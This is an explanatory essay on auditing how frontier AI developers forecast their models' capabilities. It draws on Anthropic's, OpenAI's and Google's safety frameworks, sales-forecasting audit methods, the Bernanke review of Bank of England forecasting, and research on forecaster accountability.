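# Auditing how AI developers forecast their own capabilities

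## What AI developers forecast and what depends on it

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, plan around abilities that those models do not yet have. Security work that takes a year has to begin a year before it is needed, and a data centre can take longer to build. Developers therefore estimate what their next models will be able to do and how fast they will improve, and act on those estimates well before anyone can test them. A *capability projection* is a developer's estimate of either kind that includes a date. The date is necessary because a prediction with no deadline can never be proved wrong.

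A *process audit* of a capability forecast examines which data people used, who changed the numbers and why, who approved the result, and what the company then did with it. Testing a model shows only what it can do today. Scoring a forecast, which means comparing it with the outcome, shows how far off it was but not why.

Suppose that in January a team forecasts that its next model will reach 160 by June on a *capability index*, a single scale that combines many benchmark scores. The model reaches 160, so the forecast scores perfectly. An auditor may still find that the team's method gave 168, that a manager lowered the figure to 160 without recording a reason, and that the model scored 160 only because a hardware failure shortened its training. The manager's change is an *override*, a change that a person makes to a forecast from an earlier step. The auditor would also want to compare the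 team's method with a *naive forecast*, one that follows a trivial rule such as "the past trend continues", because the effort put into a more elaborate method is wasted if it is no more accurate.

### Three kinds of projection

To extrapolate trends, evaluation staff plot past models' benchmark results or index values against time, or against the computing power used to train each model, and extend the line. Outsiders can do the same with public scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI publishes. Anthropic keeps an internal version, AECI. Safety teams need these curves to decide how often to test and how much room to leave between today's models and a dangerous level of ability.

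Anthropic's early experience suggests how rough the curves can be. The first version of its safety policy called for tests to leave a buffer of sixfold further scaling before a model became dangerous. Anthropic's public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) describes an October 2024 review, which found that evaluations in one domain were not explicitly designed for that buffer. The company's techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions", so staff relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic then removed the number from the policy but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

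Trend curves also affect spending, since a company that orders chips years ahead is acting on some view of what the extra computing will achieve. Finance and infrastructure teams, rather than safety staff, probably hold any records of that reasoning, so an audit confined to the safety team could miss a second, more optimistic forecast.

An in-training prediction concerns one particular model. The researchers training it use early test results and partly trained versions to judge what the finished system will do. That judgment informs whether training may continue and under what security. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 7 August, from early results and expert assessments, that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's safety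 framework. The company then required monitoring whenever Astra ran with tools, and estimated that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of that kind. A security incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face also contributed to these decisions. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold.

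This case is short and well dated, with a projection, consequential decisions, and an outcome 25 days later. It has two weaknesses as evidence of forecasting skill. First, "cannot rule out" is compatible with a probability of 5% or of 80%, so nobody can score the projection. Second, OpenAI made both the projection and the later finding that confirmed it.

Threshold judgements estimate when a model will cross a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a developer's policy or a rule calls for stronger safeguards or more scrutiny. They are based on trends, early results from training, and opinion about what counts as crossing. Senior people are responsible for them. At Anthropic, in-house experts draft the Risk Report, the company's recurring published assessment of catastrophic risks, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. At OpenAI, an internal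 Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and company leaders decide. If a developer judges that a threshold is a year away but a model crosses it in six months, engineers have half the time they expected to build the safeguards.

Public timelines are a looser kind of forecast. Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind, gives a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. DeepMind defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. Legg kept to that forecast in September 2026 while rejecting statements by OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive that AGI had already arrived, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview in the *Financial Times*. His forecast gives a date and a probability, and most public statements don't include both. But people who disagree about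 whether AGI has already arrived will not agree on how to score a forecast of it. A founder's personal estimate also doesn't show what his company plans on, so an auditor would have to ask whether any internal decision uses the same number.

### A threshold that a forecast can trigger

The clearest case of a rule that depends on a forecast is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, contains a threshold for automated research and development. Anthropic's models can cross it by becoming able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The threshold can also be crossed through a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires the company to "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in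 aggregate AI capabilities. Under this wording, a forecast that the rate will double is enough, even if the company has not measured a doubling.

The policy sets two baselines, and progress has to be twice as fast as both:

- the fastest extended progress that Anthropic has observed, over at least three model generations, without significant AI contributions to AI research;
- the rate that Anthropic would expect without such contributions.

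An auditor with dated scores could recompute the historical baseline. The other baseline, which assumes staff have no AI tools, can only be estimated because staff already use them. Even a company that says it has only observed a doubling therefore relies on a hypothetical projection for part of the comparison.

The current or expected rate of progress must be at least double both the historical baseline and the hypothetical baseline, which is the rate expected without AI tools. Suppose the historical rate is 10 index points a year, and that without AI tools progress would by now have slowed to 5. If the tools hold actual progress at 10, they have doubled the pace relative to a world without them, but the threshold isn't crossed because 10 is less than twice the historical rate. According to Anthropic's changelog, the July revision was meant to settle this case, since other factors could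 keep slowing progress as fast as AI speeds it up, so that the trend simply continues. The hypothetical baseline matters when progress would have sped up without AI tools. If a surge in computing would have raised it to 15 points a year anyway, the required rate rises from 20 to 30.

Besides the doubling in speed, it must be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling came from automating research or engineering, rather than from more staff, more computing or general productivity, such that a continuing trend would probably bring even greater acceleration. "Plausible" is a low standard of proof for the cause, but the claim about further acceleration is itself another forecast.

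The policy defines a doubled rate of progress as two baseline years of progress in one year. A footnote gives an example in which algorithmic efficiency and computing each increase threefold in a baseline year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling that rate gives "something like an 81×" scaleup in one year, rather than 18×, because the gains from the two baseline years multiply (9 × 9 = 81).

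If computing keeps growing at 3× a year, algorithms must supply the remaining 27×. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic progress has to run three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra (2026), who works at the evaluation nonprofit METR, arrives at a similar figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, about 2.5 to 3 times, and widens it to 2 to 3 for uncertainty. To estimate how much more labour this requires, she assumes that researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter about equally. With computing fixed, the speed of discovery then grows as the square root of labour, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times the labour. The equal weighting is an assumption and the range is wide, but it is hard to avoid the conclusion that labour must grow by more than overall progress does. A staff survey that reported doubled productivity would therefore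 be evidence of a much smaller gain in overall progress than the threshold requires.

Anthropic has changed the wording more than once. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe how the February 2026 version replaced two older thresholds with a single one, which is met by a model able to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. This could mean doubled progress or doubled researcher productivity, and in April Anthropic specified the former. In July it introduced the two current baselines and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A projection based on the February text does not necessarily apply to the July threshold, so an auditor would need to know which version the forecaster had in mind.

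The July text still does not specify an index for "aggregate capabilities", how far ahead an expected doubling may be, or how probable it must be. A company could "expect" a doubling next quarter with 90% probability or in three years with 55% probability. These gaps now matter in practice because Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold based on an expected doubling.

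Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training. Its plan at this level includes ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments, comprehensive logs of critical development work that AI tools search for problems, and Risk Reports that at least one outside party reviews. The models also count as "highly capable", which makes external review mandatory when the public version of a Risk Report leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Under a separate commitment, Anthropic would delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model. Williams and Freund objected in March that the new transparency measures "still largely rely on self-reporting". Anthropic has since given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to request an external review, but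 the company still makes the underlying forecast itself.

### Forecasts in the OpenAI and Google frameworks

OpenAI has linked forecasting to safety since its first framework of December 2023. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, summarises that framework in its entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* as a plan to "track, evaluate, forecast, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets High and Critical thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Models that reach the High threshold need safeguards before release, and those that reach the Critical threshold need them during development.

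Forecasts can trigger safety measures early. If OpenAI's "forecasts and threat models" suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company will select a version in development and apply the framework to it. Models "forecasted to reach Critical" need additional safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. Work on safeguards also begins when a system appears likely to cross a threshold.

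OpenAI's framework rates a model Critical for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI then halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A LessWrong post of May 2026, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that the speed threshold is met too late, after about three years' worth of progress. The arithmetic is correct, since seven months at five times the 2024 pace yield 35 months' worth of 2024 progress. The post also objects that the framework never defines "generational improvement" or "several months", and it contrasts the fivefold threshold with Anthropic's twofold one.

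The clause about forecasts partly answers the complaint about lateness, because safeguards are due once OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical, without waiting for the months to pass. How much this helps depends on the quality of the forecast, and the framework's main text does not specify who makes it, by what method, how far ahead or with what probability. OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to its Safety Advisory Group and the group's reasoning, so a forecast of danger that reaches the group should be on record. A team's early estimate that a model will come nowhere near Critical might never reach the group, yet an auditor would most want to see that estimate if the model proved more capable than expected.

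OpenAI's newer documents have not filled the gap. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 public summary for European and Californian rules, sorts risks into tiers, with measures for assessing models against them. It does not estimate when a model will reach any tier, although the EU's code of practice asks providers for such timelines. In August, OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training and deployment together. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, offers early guidelines for structured, evidence-based safety arguments about training runs. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

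Google builds its projection into a safety margin. For each Critical Capability Level, it sets an "alert threshold", which should flag that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of April, defines Critical Capability Levels as those at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. It also defines lower Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses Gemini 4 Argon against both kinds of level.

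Such an alert works only if someone has estimated how far capability will rise before the next full assessment. If a model family gains 10 points a year on some index and is fully assessed every six months, the alert must be set at least 5 points below the critical level. If the pace doubles, the gap must widen to 10 points or the assessments must come twice as often. Under the framework, Google may test more frequently or adjust the alert if "the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate". For machine-learning research, Google may also use evidence of how much its own work is speeding up, because it does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into such research than it does.

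The framework's description of this risk process gives no formula for the buffer and no method for estimating the rate of progress. It also allows Google to update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, provided that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Such a change may be sensible, since an alert threshold can be set too low, but it overrides the earlier margin just when that margin has begun to constrain Google. The provision does not require anyone to record the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change.

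## How forecasting audits work and why accuracy scores are not enough

The usual way to judge forecasters is to compare their forecasts with what happens. Forecasters are well calibrated if events occur about as often as they predict, so that, for example, about 80% of the many events they give an 80% chance occur. Weather services can score themselves this way because they issue a probability of rain every day and learn the result the next. AI developers make far fewer capability projections and wait months or years for the results.

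### What a score can detect

Suppose a safety team gives an 80% chance to each of a series of predictions, such as "our next model will pass this hacking test by June". An auditor wants to know whether 80% of these predictions come true or only 60%. If only 60% do, the team is wrong twice as often as it believes.

The auditor accepts a 5% risk of faulting a team whose 80% is correct, and wants an 80% chance of catching a team whose true rate is 60%. Using the normal curve as an approximation, the number of forecasts needed is:

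n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 28.6

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The auditor therefore needs about 29 independent forecasts whose outcomes are known. If the team is well calibrated, about 23 of the 29 events should happen, and the auditor would object if 19 or fewer did. Smaller faults take far more data to detect. By the same formula, the auditor would need 109 forecasts to catch a team whose "80%" events happen 70% of the time.

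A team that makes four such forecasts a year needs more than seven years to collect 29. By then it will have changed its staff, its methods and probably the benchmarks, so the score would describe a process the team no longer uses.

Making the forecasts independent is even harder. A team could predict one model's scores on 29 benchmarks in an afternoon, but a single surprise in training would push most of those scores the same way. If the outcomes have an average correlation of r, then n forecasts carry roughly as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 29 forecasts are equivalent to about three independent ones. Adding more benchmarks barely helps, because at that correlation the equivalent number never exceeds about 3.3.

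A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts, because developers act on it, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training in August 2026. If a developer predicts that a model will reach a dangerous level by June, slows training for that reason and sees the model reach the level in September, the forecast counts as a miss even though it served its purpose. Conversely, a company that has forecast an index value of 160 may keep adding computing power until its model reaches that value, which gives the forecast a perfect score.

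Auditors who try to avoid the wait by comparing a developer's errors with those of its competitors may get poor results, as sales forecasters have for decades. In Foresight (2008), a journal for practitioners, Stephan Kolassa, a forecasting researcher at a software company, reviewed the published surveys of forecast accuracy. In one series of surveys, the average error of forecasts up to three months ahead rose from 15% in 1984 to 24% in 2006, although computers and statistical methods had improved greatly. Kolassa doubted that the figures were comparable because far fewer people answered the later surveys, they probably worked for different companies, and respondents may have understood terms such as "product line" differently. He advised companies to compare themselves with their own past and to set targets for their forecasting process instead of their error.

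Kolassa's objection applies with more force to AI developers because Anthropic's internal capability index and Google's are separate scales, so a five-point miss on one cannot be compared with a five-point miss on the other. He also expected a better process to eventually improve accuracy, which is plausible but needs separate evidence.

### The sales forecasting audit

Business researchers developed the forecasting audit for companies that sell goods. A manufacturer that overestimates demand is left with unsold stock, and one that underestimates it loses orders. Davis and Mentzer (2007), in *Organizational factors in sales forecasting management*, noted that techniques had advanced significantly over three decades, but surveys of companies still showed only marginal gains in forecasting performance. They looked for the explanation in how companies organise their forecasting.

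*Conducting a Sales Forecasting Audit* (Moon, Mentzer and Smith, 2003) describes a three-phase method developed over five years and applied at 16 organisations.

In the *as-is* phase, the auditors work out how the company forecasts now. They interview the people who make the forecasts and the people who rely on them, in departments such as sales, marketing, finance and production. A written procedure is only a starting point, because staff may work around it. Fildes and Petropoulos, in *Improving Forecast Quality in Practice*, list what an auditor should ask at this stage:

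- who needs the forecast, for what decision and how far ahead;
- what information the forecasters receive, and whether it is reliable;
- whether human judgement improves on the statistical result, which forecast value added analysis measures directly;
- whether anyone can challenge the assumptions.

In the *should-be* phase, the auditors describe what world-class forecasting would look like at that company. In the *way-forward* phase, they give managers a plan for getting there from the current process. The company can start making the changes without waiting years for enough outcomes to score its forecasts.

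The auditors grade a company on four dimensions. Each has an equivalent at an AI developer:

| Dimension | Question at a manufacturer | Question at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Functional integration | Do sales, finance and production plan from the same forecast? | Do safety, research and infrastructure staff plan around the same projection of the next model? |
| Approach | What do staff forecast, and by which methods? | Do staff project an index value, a threshold date or both, and do they know when each method fails? |
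| Systems | Can forecasters get current data without copying it by hand? | Can evaluation staff retrieve old scores along with the model version and test settings? |
| Performance measurement | Does anyone measure errors, and do the results affect rewards? | Does anyone compare old projections with results at the range that safety decisions require? |

Auditors of sales forecasting often find what Moon and his co-authors call "islands of analysis", meaning departments that keep separate forecasts on their own spreadsheets. They also find managers who treat a sales target as a forecast. Fildes and Petropoulos describe one organisation that ran its forecasting entirely in Excel, where staff copied figures from sheet to sheet and hardly checked them. Of the 47 forecasters they surveyed, about 80% rated access to their own company's data as an important obstacle to better forecasts, and almost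 three in four said the same of measuring accuracy. Interventions by senior managers ranked near the bottom. Fildes and Petropoulos call that finding "quite rosy" because other research has documented the harm such interventions do.

At an AI developer, the as-is phase would compare the expectations of people who may never have compared them themselves. An auditor could separately ask four groups when they expect a model to cross a given threshold: the evaluation staff who draw the trend lines, the researchers running the next training job, the planners ordering chips, and the security engineers. If the researchers say five months and the security engineers are working to a twelve-month schedule, the auditor has found a serious problem, even before anyone knows which group is right.

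In *Getting Your Forecasting and Planning Fundamentals Right*, Alec Finney and Martin Joseph reduced the audit to three questions: how good does the company think its forecasts are, how good are they actually, and how good should they become? They applied these questions to a biotechnology group based in Paris and brought out polarised and outlying views as well as the consensus. Outlying views matter a great deal in threshold judgements. If nine people expect a dangerous capability in two years and one expects it in six months, an auditor should ask what the tenth person has seen.

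Lucent Technologies, then a large maker of telephone network equipment, is a published example from industry. Moon and Mentzer, two of the method's developers, described its audit in a 2000 article with Thomas. Lucent called its forecasting process "customer demand planning", and the article presents the audit as a means of continuous improvement, so the company was meant to keep changing the process after the auditors made their recommendations. The case is a weak test of the method because people who designed the audit helped write it up, and they had no similar unaudited company for comparison. The telecommunications boom also ended soon afterwards and Lucent's sales fell steeply, but one case is not enough to show whether the improved process gave earlier warning of that fall than the old one would have.

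The wider evidence has a similar gap. *Sales Forecasting Management* (Mentzer and Moon, 2005) reports that the research behind the audit includes two large surveys and a two-year study of 20 major companies. The label "world-class" therefore largely describes what researchers saw at companies that seemed to forecast well. The *International Journal of Forecasting* published commentaries on the audit in the same issue. *Researching sales forecasting practice* (Fildes, Bretschneider and colleagues, 2003) asked how convincing and complete the choice of dimensions was and how well it fitted other evidence. Mentzer and Moon replied, and both sides agreed that the subject was important to companies and needed more research.

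Moon and his co-authors report that companies which "responded positively" to an audit improved their forecasting significantly. But companies that follow an auditor's advice may also have better managers or more money, so they might have improved anyway. A stronger test would be to grade many companies, give the advice to a random half, and compare the two groups' forecast errors a few years later.

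There are too few frontier AI developers to run that test on them, or for an auditor to define good practice by studying 20 successful examples. The should-be phase would instead have to start from what the decisions require. For instance, if security engineers need nine months to prepare for a threshold, the company needs a process that can give a usable warning more than nine months ahead, whatever its competitors do.

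### The Bernanke review of the Bank of England

Central banks are a closer parallel to AI developers than most manufacturers are. A change in interest rates takes a year or more to have its full effect, so a central bank has to set rates using a forecast of inflation, and those rates then affect the inflation it forecast. In July 2023, after UK inflation had risen far above the Bank of England's forecasts, the Bank's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His review was published as *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024).

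Bernanke had access to much more than published figures. He and his team held about 60 interviews, including with every member of the committee that sets interest rates, senior staff, journalists, investors and rival forecasters. He spent three weeks at the Bank before its November 2023 decision, watched staff and committee members build the forecast, and had special permission to sit in on the committee's decision meetings. The team also surveyed staff, wrote case studies and compared the Bank with six other central banks.

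The Bank's forecasts compared well with others' for accuracy, given the circumstances. The comparison used the root mean squared error, which squares each miss, averages the squares and takes the square root, so that large misses count for more. For inflation one year ahead, the Bank's error rose from 0.64 percentage points in 2015–19 to 4.60 between spring 2021 and autumn 2023. In the later period, the European Central Bank's error was 4.99, Sweden's 5.01, New Zealand's 4.22 and Canada's 3.07. The average forecast from outside forecasters for the UK had an error of 4.67, and their errors had a correlation of 0.97 with the Bank's. The pandemic, disrupted supply chains and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had affected all the forecasters at once. Bernanke saw little basis for singling out the Bank for criticism.

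Bernanke found serious deficiencies in the software and models behind the Bank's forecast, which an auditor who looked only at the scores would have missed. Some key software was out of date. Staff often had to move results from one model to another by hand, and they lacked time to test the models or re-estimate them on new data. The main economic model, COMPASS, had significant shortcomings. Over the years, staff had added makeshift fixes until the system was so unwieldy that they struggled to run alternative scenarios or work out why past forecasts had missed.

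He also criticised what he called incrementalism. Staff began each quarterly forecast with the previous one and adjusted it slightly for new data. This is sensible in calm periods but can make staff slower to recognise that the economy has changed. Staff and committee members also corrected the models with their own judgements, and a correction left in place for a long time without review could hide a fault in the model.

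An AI developer could easily fall into the same habit. Suppose a team expects a model to cross a threshold in 18 months and brings the date forward by a few weeks at each quarterly review. If AI tools have meanwhile doubled the pace of research, each revision may look reasonable while the forecast lags further behind. An auditor could ask the team to make a new estimate from scratch, without showing it the old date, and compare the two.

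Bernanke gave particular attention to the difference between conditional and unconditional forecasts. An unconditional forecast is what the forecaster expects to happen, while a conditional forecast is what would happen under assumptions the forecaster may not believe. In February 2021, the Bank forecast unemployment using the convention that the government would follow its announced policies, even though many people expected it to extend its furlough scheme, which paid the wages of idle workers. The government extended the scheme soon afterwards, and unemployment was lower than the Bank had forecast. The error was partly a result of the convention, so it is weaker evidence than it seems about how well the Bank understood the labour market.

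When a conditional forecast misses, analysts can put the true values of the assumptions into the original model and run it again. The remaining error must come from the model, from human judgement or from events outside the assumptions. An AI developer could do the same with a projection that assumed a certain amount of computing power. Suppose it forecast 160 on its index and got 150, because some chips arrived late and for other reasons. If the model gives 152 when rerun with the late deliveries included, the late chips account for eight of the ten points of error. This works only if staff kept the assumptions and the model.

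Bernanke made 12 recommendations. He told the Bank to modernise its data software, maintain its models and replace or thoroughly rebuild COMPASS. Staff should trace significant errors to their sources and regularly discuss with the committee whether the models or judgements needed to change. He wanted the Bank to reward people for building up expertise, after finding that forecasting staff had spent only about three years in their roles on average. He also recommended publishing alternative scenarios, emphasising the single central forecast less and dropping the Bank's "fan charts", which show a range of possible outcomes as a widening band. In their place, the Bank could publish its record of errors and how it had addressed their causes. He advised the Bank to fix its software and models first because so much depended on them.

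The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 recommendations on the day the review appeared, but did not publish its first full evaluation under the new approach until January 2026. The *Forecast Evaluation Report* (Bank of England, 2026) tests the forecasts for accuracy (the size of the errors), unbiasedness (no consistent tendency to be too high or too low) and efficiency (good use of the information forecasters had at the time). To keep the comparison with rival methods fair, staff gave those methods only the data that existed when each forecast was made. The Bank also published its code so that outsiders could check the work.

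None of the alternatives, which included simple statistical models and a survey of outside forecasters, would have beaten the Bank's forecasts over the past decade. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) also found the Bank's inflation forecasts accurate relative to common benchmarks, despite the large recent errors. But the Bank's staff found that it had overpredicted unemployment since 2015, that its wage forecasts showed signs of bias before and after the pandemic, and that its forecasts of growth, wages and unemployment had not made full use of the available information. They could run these tests because the Bank has published forecasts four times a year for decades, and no AI developer has a comparable record.

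Staff also analysed the largest forecast error. Inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than eight percentage points above the forecasts of mid-2021. Unexpected energy prices explained about half of the gap, and other global factors most of the rest. Staff could not fully explain why inflation then stayed high for so long, but suggested that companies may have lastingly changed how they set prices and wages. An accuracy score alone would not have separated the unforeseeable part of the error from the part the Bank could learn from.

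The Bank has also changed the status of the forecast, which used to represent the committee's "best collective judgement" and is now a staff proposal that a majority of members consider a reasonable baseline. In April 2026 the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. By July, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) had a central projection again, alongside scenarios.

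*Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026), a speech by a member of the interest-rate committee, describes how inflation turned out persistently lower than forecast from February 2025 to February 2026. Taylor partly blames the Bank's convention of assuming that interest rates will follow the path implied by financial markets, which had been too high to predict rates well. High rates lower forecast inflation, so the forecasts had to imply extra demand to keep inflation near the 2% target, and that demand did not appear. Taylor adds that the Bank has built every forecast on the previous one, which allows such distortions to accumulate. Bernanke had criticised this practice two years earlier. An auditor of an AI developer should therefore plan to return, since a company can accept a recommendation in full and still continue the practice it was meant to change.

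Bernanke left open whether the Bank's staff should own the forecast instead of the committee. Aikman and Barwell (2026) report much discussion of this question in the reactions they collected from economists who follow the Bank. An AI developer faces the same choice. If the executives who decide whether to release a model also approve the projection of what it will be able to do, outsiders cannot tell whether they changed the projection to suit the decision.

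### When a good process forecasts badly

The main objection to process audits is that a company could pass every check and still be wrong. A team might document its data, follow its method exactly and get every signature, but extrapolate a trend that is about to end. The Bernanke review gives this objection some support. The Bank of England had outdated tools and questionable habits, yet its forecasts were about as good as those of other forecasters. The shocks may have been large enough to outweigh any difference in process quality, or other central banks may have had similar weaknesses that nobody had examined as closely. In either case, the comparison does not establish that better processes produce better forecasts.

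An audit can also change how people forecast. Psychologists distinguish *process accountability*, in which people must justify how they reached a judgement, from *outcome accountability*, in which they answer only for whether it was right. Process audits rely mainly on the first kind, and scoring systems rely mainly on the second.

Early experiments tended to favour process accountability. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed a large body of research and found that accountability could reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on the arrangement. People think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and sound reasoning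 than about a particular answer. People tend to move towards an audience's views when they know them, and to defend any position they have already committed to.

In an experiment that Philip Tetlock and Jae Il Kim published in 1987, participants read people's answers to part of a personality test and predicted their other answers. Participants who knew from the start that they would have to explain their predictions were more accurate and less overconfident than those who learned this only after reading the answers. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) cites the experiment as one of the cases in which accountability improved calibration. But Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice".

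Later experiments exposed a weakness in process accountability. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) found in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* that people who had to justify their process tended to follow a rule too closely, while people who answered for outcomes tended to depart from it too readily. Group norms could offset both tendencies. For a capability forecaster, the rule might be "extend the past trend". A strict process audit could make staff reluctant to abandon the trend when they have reason to think it is breaking, because the trend is easier to defend to an auditor.

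*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes the largest test, in which more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament were randomly assigned to one of four groups. The control group was not accountable. The second group was accountable for the quality of its reasoning, judged against guidelines the forecasters had been taught. The third was accountable for accuracy, and a hybrid group was accountable for both.

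Taken together, the accountability groups outperformed the control group. Forecasters held accountable for their outcomes were more accurate than those held accountable for their reasoning process, which contradicts the advice to judge people only on their process. But the process group shared more useful knowledge, and people who read their explanations made better forecasts as a result. The hybrid group, which was accountable for both, was more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge better than the outcome group.

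These results do not transfer directly to AI companies. The tournament's questions were mostly about world politics, and many closed within months, so forecasters who were held accountable for outcomes got regular feedback, which someone who makes four capability projections a year does not get. The study's lead author, Welton Chang, also found in his dissertation, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), that accountability generally did not improve performance on tasks with a large element of chance or a strong political charge, and sometimes made it worse. Capability projections often have both features. A threshold judgement can delay a product, and staff may know which answer their managers would prefer.

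Chang and his co-authors also suggest a way to detect box-ticking, which is to check whether people who use sound practices more also forecast better. They should if they apply the practices thoughtfully, but there should be no relationship if they follow them without thought. An auditor at an AI developer could run a small version of this test by comparing teams or individuals, if the company collects enough forecasts with outcomes.

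The company can collect them by asking many small questions alongside the few large ones. Staff could predict the next partly trained model's score on a test, how long an evaluation will take, or whether a safeguard will be ready on its planned date. If these forecasts were spread across different projects, they could produce the 29 independent results within months. The auditor could score them. For the rare projections about dangerous capabilities, the auditor could examine the forecasters' reasoning, after telling them in advance that it would do so and without revealing any view on how fast AI will progress. The auditor would have to report the two kinds of result separately. Fildes and Petropoulos warn that companies often average their accuracy across short and long ranges, which makes it look better than it is. A team that predicts next month's benchmark scores well may still have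 no idea what its models will be able to do in two years.

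## Checking the data and the records

An auditor has to know whether the forecasters' numbers were right and complete before judging their reasoning. Suppose a developer released a leading model every four months from 1 January 2025 to 1 January 2026, and the models scored 140, 146, 149 and 157 on the developer's capability index. The best-fitting straight line through those scores rises by 1.35 points a month. It reaches 164 on 1 July 2026 and 170, where the developer has set a capability threshold, in early November.

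The company also has an unreleased model that scored 164 on 1 February 2026. With that score added, the line rises by 1.66 points a month and reaches 170 in late July. Both calculations are correct, but if the forecasters leave out the unreleased model, the security team gets about three and a half months less warning.

### Tracing each input

An auditor traces a benchmark score from the figure in the forecast back to the log of the original test run. The log should identify the exact model, the version of the test, the number of attempts, the amount of computation allowed per question and the *scaffold*, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. If the company has kept the old model, the auditor can also rerun some of the tests.

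A change in any of these conditions can look like a change in ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 opens with a dated list of corrections, which lets an auditor find such changes. The correction of 10 February lowered one score from 70.7% to 70.6%, which hardly matters. The correction of 6 February changed every mention of the test "OSWorld" to "OSWorld-Verified". This matters more, because a forecaster who plots results from both on one line is mixing two versions of a test.

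Scores also mislead when a test *saturates*, meaning models solve nearly all of it. If a new model fails half as often as the last one, its score rises from 50% to 75% on a hard test, but only from 95% to 97.5% on a nearly saturated one. A trend line through the second pair of scores would suggest that progress had almost stopped. The evaluation nonprofit METR ran into this problem with its "time horizon", which measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before models fail it too often. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), most of the original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less. METR added longer ones, but by early 2026 models had nearly saturated the expanded set too. An auditor should ask how many tasks the best model still fails, and whether those tasks are hard or broken.

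To find missing models, the auditor can compare the large training jobs in the company's computing records with the models in the forecast. Every omission needs a reason. There can be a real gap even when the company discloses it. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions an internal Anthropic model that scored about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the company's index, with wide error bars, before it had completed the full set of tests.

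Training compute, the calculation used to train a model, is easier to check because two separate records should agree. The auditor can estimate it from hardware records by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For 20,000 chips running for 90 days at 40% of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total is about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The auditor can also estimate it from the model's size and training data. A common approximation for standard language models is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a fragment of text) in training. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 26 trillion tokens also comes to about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the two totals disagree, one of the records is probably incomplete. Even if they agree, they may leave out abandoned runs, small experiments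 and the computing that older models used to write training data.

Such omissions distort estimates of the next input, algorithmic efficiency. Researchers infer it from how much less computing a new method needs to reach the same score. If an old model used 9 units of computing and a new one used 3, the gain appears to be threefold. But if generating the new model's training data took another 3 units, the gain is only 1.5-fold. The auditor should ask for experiments that train the old and new methods side by side at more than one size, since a gain in small models may shrink or grow in large ones.

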